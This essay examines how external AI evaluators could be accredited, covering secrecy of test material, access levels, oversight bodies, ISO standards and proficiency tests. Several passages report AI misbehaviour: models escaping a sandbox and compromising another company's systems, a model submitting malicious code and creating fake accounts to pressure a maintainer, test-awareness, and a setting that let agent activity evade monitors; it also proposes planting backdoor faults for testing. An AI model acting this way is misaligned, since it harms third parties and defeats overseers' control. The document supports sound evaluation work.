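# Accrediting External AI Evaluators: Quality Thresholds, Public Trust and the Alternative of Full Disclosure

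## What external AI evaluators do and why part of their work is secret

An external AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system or examines the developer's safety practices. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and the severe harms they might make possible, from biological weapons to cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit, measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that nobody gave the model. SecureBio works on biological risks. Governments also run testing bodies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper that Google supported, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage,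 Dreksler and colleagues (2026), many of whom work in the field, estimate that it has only a few hundred specialised staff.

Much of what these organisations learn stays secret, partly because publishing it would help attackers or spoil the tests. Brundage and colleagues, among others, want an independent body to examine evaluators and accredit those it finds competent and impartial. They hope that outsiders could then rely on an evaluator's conclusions without seeing the material behind them.

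### A test and its one-page summary

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and says that it gives novices no real help with a dangerous biology task. To test this claim, an outside evaluator recruits sixty people with no laboratory training and asks each to write a plan for the task. Thirty can use the model and a search engine, and thirty can use only the search engine. Biologists grade the plans without knowing who had which tools. The model's "uplift" is how much better the group with the model does. The evaluator also asks the model a hundred written questions about the steps where beginners tend to fail. Some weeks later, the developer publishes a single page stating that an independent evaluator found no meaningful uplift.

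Hurel and colleagues call the trial with volunteers a human uplift evaluation and the question set a dangerous capability assessment. Evaluators also run propensity assessments, which look for tendencies such as deception or sabotage, and safeguard tests, in which they try to get past a model's refusals and filters.

External evaluators can play different roles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes evaluators who confirm the developer's own tests, by re-running them or checking the reasoning, from those who test the developer's claim with their own methods and those who lend the developer skills it lacks. In the biology case, the evaluator used its own method, which involved sixty volunteers. If it had only re-marked the developer's question set or helped to write it, the published page could have included the same sentence, but the evidence for it would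 have been much weaker.

Auditing a company is a wider job than testing a model. An evaluator that checks claims or practices against set criteria is an auditor, and Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor in the biology case would want to know whether customers got the version that was tested, whether managers had overruled the company's own biologists, and how well the company guards the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. A company could fail such an audit even if its model passed the test. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense was not yet practised, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

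Certification means that the model, company or person examined meets a standard. Accreditation is a judgment about the examiner, and it covers only specified kinds of work. For example, accreditation to run biology trials with human novices would not imply that an evaluator was skilled at testing for hacking, or that any model it examined was safe. Registration, which is weaker than either, puts an evaluator on an official list and may require it to disclose its owners or funding, but it need not involve any test of competence.

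### What evaluators withhold, and why

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), government evaluators urge their peers to publish as much as they safely can, including their methods, the model's settings, the statistical uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The ten members of an international network of government testing bodies agree that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but they have not agreed what to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question. In practice, evaluators may withhold four kinds of information.

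The most obvious reason to keep part of an evaluation secret is that it contains hazardous content. The hundred questions in the biology case come with correct answers, which explain how to get past the steps that stop amateurs. The best of the volunteers' plans might be even more dangerous. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked such a dataset, perhaps illustrating it with harmless made-up examples, and to show the contents only to vetted recipients who need them.

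Even harmless test items may need to be kept secret. Developers train models on text from the internet, so once a question and its answer are online, later models may have learned the answer. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination, and it makes the score misleading. ISED favors withholding a large share of any test set, since a developer can generate practice material from whatever part is public, but concedes that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. Evaluators need to measure how much publication weakens a test in practice.

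While testing a model's safeguards, an evaluator may find a prompt that makes the model answer a request it should refuse, known as a "jailbreak". Anyone could use a full account of the jailbreak until the developer fixed the flaw. ISED would have evaluators send the details securely to the developer, which needs them, or to government institutes, and give the public only a high-level description.

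The rest is company secrets about how the developer built the model and what data and how much computing power it used. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy: some safety information could be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Secrets can also leak through technical channels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next words can infer facts about its size and architecture.

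Some of these reasons for secrecy are stronger than others. Hazardous content can harm the public no matter who publishes it or when. A harmless test item no longer needs to be secret once the evaluator retires the test, and an attack method loses most of its danger once a fix holds. Protecting company secrets mainly benefits the company, though it also protects the public, because a thief with the model's weights could remove its safeguards. This is also the reason developers can most easily misuse to hide embarrassing results. Brundage and colleagues accept that some omissions are legitimate, but judge that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining the gaps in current reporting.

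### Evaluation integrity

Keeping test items secret is meant to protect evaluation integrity, which requires both a test that measures what it claims to measure and an evaluator who is not pressured into distorting the result. Either can fail without the other, as when a scrupulous evaluator runs a test whose items have leaked, or when a report softens the results of a valid test.

An evaluation's validity depends first on its design. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of questions about pathogens, which may measure the ability to create a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Chance also affects scores. In an example from ISED, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of scores expected from similar questions, runs from 74 to 89, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

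A valid test can also become less reliable over time. Contamination usually raises scores, but on a test for dangerous skills a developer could lower them by training the model to refuse those hundred questions without removing the skill. The model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 model in which explicit signs of such awareness rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one phase of training.

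Evaluators' dependence on developers can affect how they report results. Suppose the volunteers with the model did slightly better, but the difference might be luck. "A small uplift, within the margin of error" and "no meaningful uplift" both describe that result. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to prefer the second, milder wording, even if nobody asks for it. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no frontier AI company own or govern them, and that they accept no payment that depends on what they find.

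### External evaluation in 2026

How much an evaluator can discover depends on the access the developer gives it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort this access into three levels, which Hurel and colleagues adopt with some further detail.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send it questions and read the outputs | Basic documentation |
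| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | More detail on training, safeguards and internal test results |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the internals, including the weights | Comprehensive records, including design reasons and security architecture |

Even with black-box access, the results depend on which version of the model the evaluator tests. The ordinary public product has the same refusals and filters that customers encounter, so a low score in the biology test may show only that these safeguards worked. A "helpful-only" version, without refusals, gives a better idea of what an attacker could get by breaking these safeguards.

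Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the start of 2026 had the same access as any member of the public. Their survey rests partly on their own experience because so little has been published. A few evaluators got early or privileged access, but it was usually black-box, and they rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internals. Testing seldom lasted more than a few weeks. Charnock and colleagues report in their January paper on access levels that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

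Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Testing at that stage misses whatever happens while the developer uses the model in-house. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

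The remedy now being tried is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own staff. Charnock and colleagues, in their September paper on the practice, date the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity slip past the monitors, a flaw METR thought hard to spot without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. This is fair evidence that deeper access helps evaluators find flaws. In the next assessment, METR and the research group Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident and could not query the model involved.

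In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access. Anthropic said in October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It is doubtful that these pilots fulfil the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as "much more restrictive", and the commentator Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the commitment remains unmet. Most outside testing still runs through a remote interface.

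Contracts between developers and evaluators determine how much of the work becomes public. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two sides almost always negotiate these contracts privately, case by case, and even regulators rarely see the terms on scope, access and publication. Companies often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, so the evaluator risks compromising its test each time it uses it.

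The autumn agreements are more open about their own terms. Six Apollo Research staff are to spend four months at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of that work. Transluce published its terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests in advance, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will publish its risk assessments of Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Such redactions can protect the public or the company's reputation, and outsiders cannot tell which from the redacted text. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving developers only a narrow right to redact and having the evaluator state whether a redaction affects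 the conclusions.

Developers publish little detail about external evaluations. They mostly report them in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a model. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards are inconsistent and often don't describe the evaluators' methods. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessors without naming them. Some analyses suggest that reporting has got worse over time.

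The one-page biology summary omits details a reader would want: how many volunteers took part, whether the model's refusals were switched on, whether the questions covered the hard steps, whether the model had already been trained on them, and who chose the final wording. Giving evaluators deeper access does not directly help this reader and may widen the gap between what evaluators know and what the reader can check, because embedded evaluators draw on staff interviews and live systems that no outsider can re-examine. The reader therefore has to judge the evaluator instead of the evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "adequately qualified" external evaluators, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, the field has yet to develop a way to identify qualified assessors. For now, readers have only the evaluator's name and reputation to rely on, and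 some system cards omit the name.

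## The case for accrediting evaluators and keeping test material confidential

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September and have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external safety auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Developers could therefore keep their pledges whether they hired thorough auditors or lenient ones.

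The best argument for letting accredited evaluators keep most of their test material confidential is that it allows a more thorough examination. If evaluators had to publish everything, developers would show them only what was safe to make public. An evaluator who can keep secrets may be able to read incident reports, interview staff and test a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The public would see only a short conclusion, but it would be based on more evidence than a fully published evaluation could use.

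### The argument from other industries

Brundage and colleagues base their case on the premises that many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, that interpreting them takes expertise, and that developers should not be trusted to check their own work. Their final premise is that other industries already deal with these problems by letting auditors see private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

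Developers withhold important details, including some of their analysis of how people might use models to build biological or chemical weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more, partly because companies may use some dangerous systems only in-house and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, so that its answers alone would mislead. Deciding which secrets are legitimate takes judgement. The case for confidentiality is convincing for answer keys and working jailbreaks, but it doesn't justify hiding how many volunteers took part in a biology trial.

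The claim that evaluation requires expertise is also factual, and hard to dispute. Most people who read the model's answers to a hundred questions about pathogens could not tell whether any would help an amateur get past a difficult step. But the need for experts doesn't justify secrecy, because if the evaluator published the answers, other experts could read them on the public's behalf.

One objection to developers checking their own systems is that they compete on speed, and their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a release early. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, accepted that companies' internal assessments were more mature than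 outside ones at the time, but judged that internal assessments were unlikely to be enough. There is also some evidence that outside testing helps, since British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. These points support independent checks of any kind, including checks by researchers who publish everything.

Auditors in other industries see private information and publish conclusions, as financial auditors routinely do. Whether outsiders can safely rely on those conclusions is a matter of judgement, and Brundage and colleagues themselves describe Enron and Wirecard as catastrophic failures. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

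The comparison with finance is also imperfect. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from an organisation that promotes independent assessment of AI, notes that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books at a fixed date, while an AI system keeps changing and may answer the same question differently on different days. Accountants also have shared rules to audit against, which AI evaluators mostly lack. Fathom concludes that AI evaluation can adopt the institutions of older professions but few of their techniques.

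Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full audit report. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and the level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the audit can support. The company could write this summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. The report must also give the reasons for anything it leaves out. In the biology case, readers would never see the questions, but they should learn if the developer had declined to supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

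Private checking would partly replace public replication. A second auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion.

### Why buyers cannot judge evaluators for themselves

These four premises support independent auditing, but the case for accrediting auditors also requires that the people who rely on them cannot tell good ones from bad ones.

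Shea Brown, who founded the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", and would build accreditation before any other part of the field's infrastructure. Large companies tend to turn to one of a few well-known evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. This makes it hard to compare one firm's findings with another's.

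If buyers cannot judge the quality of evaluators' work, they are likely to choose on price, and evaluators who do careful, expensive work will lose business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The problem may be worse for frontier models, because the developer chooses the evaluator while the public relies on the evaluation. Better information for buyers would not solve this, since a developer that could judge quality perfectly might still prefer a lenient evaluator. A rule that only evaluations by accredited evaluators are accepted might solve it.

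Many of the people making this argument would profit from accreditation. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. BABL AI sells audits, as does A-LIGN, whose Patrick Sullivan also spoke to Fathom in favour of accreditors. A scheme could bring such firms customers and keep out cheaper rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has co-authors who work for evaluators and assurance companies. The argument may still be right, and sellers are well placed to see how buyers choose. But Desai and Fathom offer only testimony from interested parties, with no measure of how often buyers choose badly.

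Confidentiality makes an evaluator harder to judge. A buyer who doubts an evaluation can pay another expert to review it if it is published, but usually not if it is confidential. Two years before the White House accord, NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) suggested that protecting sensitive information and ensuring independence and expertise "may militate towards a certification process for qualified auditors", which amounts to accreditation.

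However, NTIA did not treat accreditation as a substitute for openness. It wanted evaluators to "show their work" so that others could evaluate them in turn, especially where they had no agreed standards to follow. It also said that disclosing an audit's scope and methods was critical to the audit's credibility, and proposed a national registry of audits that could be disclosed. Evaluators of frontier models still have few agreed standards, so NTIA's reasoning supports combining accreditation with a good deal of disclosure.

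### The proposed institutions

Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions. One is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The AI version would be a private non-profit, so that it could pay more than the government does and compete for scarce specialists, but the government would have the final say on its standards.

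This body would set minimum standards for auditors, inspect their work, and grant or revoke accreditation. It could fine auditors for serious violations or refer them for enforcement. As one way to inspect audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Repeating a biology trial might reveal that it was badly run, which the body could miss if it only read the evaluator's manuals.

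Brundage and colleagues also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. To prevent this, they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, drawing funding from varied sources, and choosing many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

The other institution is an accreditation programme with several tiers. People at the basic tier would show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. They could then earn specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. An organisation would qualify through its accredited staff and quality-control systems. People without accreditation could still do limited technical jobs, which matters in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues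 particularly hope to recruit academics, who have many of the right skills and could use the extra income.

Not every test would need an accredited evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. At the lowest, a single organisation without accreditation could carry out the audit, which would take a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second level would require accredited evaluators, several months and perhaps $1 million or more. At the third, which they do not think feasible yet, several accredited auditors would work for years, paid by someone other than the developer, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports.

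Policymakers would have to create the oversight body, which could take years. Evaluators could start the accreditation programme themselves sooner, but members of a small field would then be accrediting one another, and the public would have little reason to trust the result until an outside body was in place.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, worry instead that any fixed standard for AI audits soon goes out of date. They argue that a standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. They therefore want a permanent board that keeps revising its guidance and relies more on broad principles than on detailed rules. They also call for certification procedures for auditors. Their board would mainly define what makes a good audit, whereas the body that Brundage and colleagues propose would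 also punish auditors who fell short.

Manheim and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to sign confidentiality agreements, which help them work inside a company and talk freely to its engineers. But they insist that the agreements be public, so that readers know what an evaluator may be unable to say. They also want evaluators to report failures that the developer fixed before release. If a model had given the volunteers dangerous help and the company had then patched it, the public would hear about both. These conditions would make confidential evaluation much easier to trust without requiring anyone to publish test questions.

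### Moving trust from the evaluator to the accreditation body

Under accreditation, the reader of a one-page summary has to trust the body that accredited the evaluator, rather than the evaluator itself. Sullivan told Fathom that accreditors sit above audit firms and make sure everyone follows the right rules. Accreditation helps the reader only if outsiders can judge the accreditor more easily than they could have judged the evaluator.

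Suppose that 60 out of 100 evaluators do sound work. A careful accreditation body approves 54 of the sound evaluators and 12 of the other 40, so 82 per cent of the evaluators it accredits are sound (54 out of 66). A lax body approves the same 54 but also 36 of the unsound ones, so only 60 per cent of the evaluators it accredits are sound (54 out of 90). That is the same share as in the whole field, so its accreditation is no help in choosing an evaluator. Someone who cannot tell which kind of body is in charge does not know how far to rely on accreditation, and may be worse off than without it if it makes them less cautious.

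An accreditation body could be easier to judge than the evaluators it accredits, mainly because much less of its work is dangerous to publish. A limit on how much income an evaluator may get from one client does not help anyone make a weapon, and neither does a list of evaluators who lost their accreditation and why. The body could therefore publish most of its rules and decisions even though the evaluators could not publish their tests.

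One accrediting body would also be easier to monitor than dozens of evaluators working under private contracts. Over time, its decisions would form a record that a single confidential evaluation can't provide. Outsiders could see how many applicants it turned down, whether it ever acted against an evaluator that large developers liked, and how often a repeated audit reached a different conclusion.

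The accrediting body might also have better incentives, because it would not need a developer's permission to do its next job. This depends on who pays for it. If it relied on fees from the evaluators it accredited, it would have a reason to please them, much as evaluators now have a reason to please developers.

An accrediting body is also harder to judge in AI evaluation than in many industries, where bad checking eventually shows when a bridge collapses or a company goes bankrupt. The worst harms that frontier evaluators test for may be very rare, so a lax body could look successful for years. Repeat audits would help, but two auditors with the same blind spot would agree and both be wrong, so the body would also need to test evaluators on cases where it already knew the answer.

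To judge evaluators well, the accrediting body's staff would have to see and understand the hazardous test material. They would probably come from the same few hundred specialists who now work as evaluators, so some would be judging former colleagues.

The transfer of trust is therefore worthwhile only if the accrediting body sees the confidential evidence, publishes its rules, decisions and error rates, gets its funding from outside the firms it might need to punish, and can withdraw accreditation. Even then, the reader needs to know what access the evaluator had, since a good evaluator with three weeks and ordinary public access can still miss a dangerous capability.

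Cryptography might eventually make some of this trust unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing it, and anyone can check the proof. Brundage and colleagues consider the technique promising but still too computationally demanding for practical use at scale. Developers might one day use it to prove that a model got a certain score on a secret test, but an expert would still have to judge whether the test included the right questions.

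## How an accreditation body could assess and approve an evaluator

Accreditation bodies already assess laboratories, inspectors and certifiers in many industries, and they follow a common procedure. ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO/IEC, 2017), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out what an accreditation body must do, from receiving an application to withdrawing accreditation. Most of these steps would carry over to AI with little change, but it is harder to decide what an AI evaluator should have to show at each one.

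### Standards for tests, inspections and management audits

Standard 17011 governs the accreditation body. Other standards govern the organisations it accredits, which do quite different kinds of work.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What they examine | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The competence of laboratories, inspectors and certifiers | Accrediting an evaluator |
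| 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measurable properties of an item | Scoring a model on a hundred biology questions |
| 17020 | Inspection bodies | Whether an item or process meets stated requirements | Checking a developer's safeguards against its safety policy |
| 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | How a company organises and controls its AI work | Auditing how a developer decides on releases |

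Standard 17025 fits most model testing. It requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed or changed, to estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where it can, to compare them with other laboratories' results. An evaluator that reported a score of 83 out of 100 without estimating a margin of error would not meet the standard.

Inspection leaves more to professional judgement. ISO/IEC (2026) define it as examining an item, such as a product, installation or process, and determining whether it conforms to requirements. These can come from a regulation, a contract or a company's own specifications. The current edition of ISO/IEC 17020 appeared in March 2026, and UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, gives accredited inspection bodies three years to move to it (*ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*).

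Only 42006 deals specifically with AI, and it concerns management audits. ISO/IEC (2025) wrote it for organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. It adds to 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, notes that this is a new certification market that needs its own competence criteria. The ISO/IEC final draft also has an annex on how much time an audit should take. But a certifier could meet all these requirements without ever having put a question to a model. In the biology case, it could find that the developer had put someone in charge of biological risk and kept good records, but it would not know whether the model helped novices.

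An audit of a frontier developer would combine all three kinds of work, so one evaluator might need several accreditations, or several evaluators might share the job. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, shows that an inspection body may subcontract inspections only in exceptional circumstances. But Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common in AI auditing for some years, because few organisations have all the necessary skills. An AI scheme based on ISO/IEC 17020 would have to relax this rule and make one lead evaluator responsible for the whole audit.

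### From the application to a live evaluation

If the evaluator in the biology case applies for accreditation, ISO/IEC 17011 requires it to describe its legal status, staff, technical resources and locations, including online ones, and to define the scope it wants. A testing laboratory's scope covers what it tests, which properties it measures and what types of test it runs. The biology evaluator might seek accreditation for randomised trials that measure how much text-based models help people without laboratory training to plan biological tasks. That scope would exclude tests of AI agents that operate laboratory equipment.

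Such a narrow scope could soon be out of date, so the standard lets a body grant a "flexible scope", which allows the evaluator to change its methods within the competence the body has confirmed. The biology evaluator could then write new questions or revise its grading guide without reapplying, but it would have to apply for an extension before testing laboratory agents.

Before going further, the accreditation body must check that it is able to assess the applicant. It needs assessors who know the specific field, and it must tell the applicant who they are and where they work, so that the applicant can object. The right to object matters in a small field, where the only qualified assessor may work for a rival and would see the applicant's private methods. If the body can't find suitable assessors, it should tell the applicant that it can't yet assess that scope.

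The assessors then read the applicant's documents, and the body can stop the process at this stage if the documents are poor. For the biology trial, the assessors would want the written protocol, the grading guide, the contract with the developer and the calculation behind the choice of sixty volunteers.

The assessors also interview staff, because even a good manual may go unread. They might ask a junior tester what she would do if the developer replaced the model halfway through the trial. If her answer differs from the manual, or from her manager's answer, the evaluator probably doesn't follow its own procedure. ISO/IEC 17011 also allows file reviews and unannounced visits.

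Next, the assessors watch the evaluator at work, which the standard calls witnessing. The accreditation body must justify leaving this out. *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019), from IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, set detailed, mandatory rules for witnessing in one branch of accreditation. At the biology trial, the assessors could check whether anyone in the search-only group was using a chatbot on their phone, and whether the graders could guess which plans came from which group. They could also see how staff responded if the developer called to question an early result.

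The accreditation body's assessors need the developer's consent to watch a live evaluation. Standard 17011 requires evaluators, where applicable, to have contracts that oblige their clients to admit the assessors. AI developers would have to let a second group of outsiders see work on unreleased models, and some would resist. The assessors could watch a rehearsal on an older model instead, but they would not see any pressure that a real client puts on the evaluator. Even a live observation shows only that the staff can do the work properly while being watched.

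### Six thresholds for an evaluator

The assessors need criteria for judging this evidence. Singapore and California have written their own, and the ISO/IEC standards supply parts of others. A full set for AI evaluators would need at least six thresholds.

Technical competence is the most obvious thing to assess. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who had experience of checking AI systems or of the related standards and training. They agreed that people who do this work need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. The paper recommends separate certification tracks for different specialisms. For the biology scope, an accreditation body could require at least one scientist with relevant laboratory experience and one statistician who has run randomised trials.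 CVs would be weak evidence of competence. Records of supervised work are better, and NATA lists a mentored period for new inspectors among the requirements of 17020. The best evidence would be a good result on a test whose answer the organiser already knows.

To meet a threshold for method quality, an evaluator would have to show that its tests measure what it claims they measure. Most tests of frontier models are new or adapted, so the rule that laboratories and inspectors must validate non-standard methods would apply to nearly everything an evaluator does. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from ten governments' testing bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests what this evidence might include. It advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, inspect the questions by hand where possible and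 consider the risk of contamination. If software grades the answers, it advises them to compare the software's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

That guidance covers only automated tests, so the biology trial would need other evidence. The assessors could ask for an analysis plan that the evaluator wrote before recruiting anyone, and for the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. With thirty people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large true difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the volunteers' grades vary). It would miss a true gain of half a standard deviation about half the time. The assessors should therefore not accept "no meaningful uplift" as a fair summary unless the evaluator had good reason to think that gains too small to detect reliably were harmless.

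Rules on independence are easier to write, partly because other industries already have so many. According to NATA, 17020 forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five frontier developers would get 20 per cent from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit for this reason. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and have everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Evidence of independence would include accounts, contracts, declarations of shareholdings and a list of where staff used to work. There is a larger dispute about whether developers should pay evaluators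 at all.

An AI scheme that copied the independence rule in 17020 word for word could exclude many evaluators. Under that rule, the strictest class of inspection body, Type A, may not design, supply, own or use the items it inspects, or similar competing items. This makes sense for lifts or boilers, but many AI evaluators use commercial models to grade answers, and some of these models come from the developers they test. The scheme might instead forbid an evaluator to grade a developer's model with another model from the same developer, unless it had checked the marks against human ones.

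ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to protect their data against unauthorised access, tampering and loss, and to record system failures. An evaluator that holds answers to questions about pathogens should have to meet a higher standard than one that holds secret but harmless mathematics problems. As evidence, it could offer access logs, proof that it keeps answer keys on separate machines, and a report from outside specialists who tried to break in. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices.

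The evaluator must also keep its test questions secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without consent, and that evaluators consider planting "canary" data, distinctive text that could later show whether a model was trained on it. Technology may eventually let each side keep its secrets from the other. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

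Safe conduct of tests needs the most new thinking, because the corresponding rule in 17020 covers safety equipment and instructions for carrying out inspections safely, while an AI test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. An accreditation body could require evaluators to block internet access unless the test needs it, have a named person approve every outside system the model can reach, and keep someone on duty with the power to stop the run. Assessors could check these controls by asking staff, without warning, to stop a run. They could also place a harmless decoy outside the permitted area and see whether an alarm sounds when the model contacts it.

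The last threshold is honest reporting. The assessors would choose some of the evaluator's past reports and compare them with the raw data and earlier drafts. NATA notes that the new 17020 requires inspection bodies to keep the original and amended versions of any record, with the date. In the biology case, assessors could use such records to find out who had changed "a small uplift, within the margin of error" to "no meaningful uplift", and whether the developer had asked for it. If a company refused access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Reporting templates would make omissions easier to spot.

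Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body must keep what it learns confidential unless the client publishes it, the two agree to release it, or the law or a contract requires disclosure. An evaluator could therefore meet the inspection standard in full without the public seeing any of its findings. A scheme meant to inform the public would have to make publishing a minimum summary of findings a condition of accreditation.

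### Proficiency tests

Most of this evidence concerns how an evaluator works, whereas a proficiency test checks whether the evaluator gets the right answer. The organiser has several evaluators examine the same item, whose properties it already knows, and scores them on how close their answers are to the known ones.

For AI, the organiser could take a model whose weights are public and train faults into it, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals or a habit of giving wrong answers about one chemical. Suppose the model has 20 planted faults and the pass mark is 16. An evaluator that finds 90 per cent of faults on average will pass about 96 per cent of the time, while one that finds 60 per cent will pass about 5 per cent of the time.

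How much confidence the public can place in a pass depends on who applies. If half of the applicants are of the better kind, about 95 per cent of those who pass will be too. If only a fifth are, the figure drops to about 82 per cent, because out of 1,000 applicants, about 191 of the 200 better evaluators would pass, along with about 41 of the 800 weaker ones. The figure drops even though the test is just as accurate, because more weak applicants take it and some pass by luck. A new field might well have this problem if it attracts many inexperienced firms.

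The organiser could raise the pass mark to 18. Fewer than 1 per cent of the weaker evaluators would then pass, but only 68 per cent of the better ones would, which is a serious loss when good evaluators are scarce. A second test would separate the two groups better. Retakes help weak applicants. An evaluator with a 5 per cent chance of passing has about a 15 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the accreditation body should limit retakes and count the failures.

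These figures hold only if finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another. In practice, an evaluator might miss every fault of one kind because it lacked one technique, so the organiser should plant several kinds. The organiser should also deduct marks for false alarms, because otherwise an evaluator could pass by reporting every oddity as a fault.

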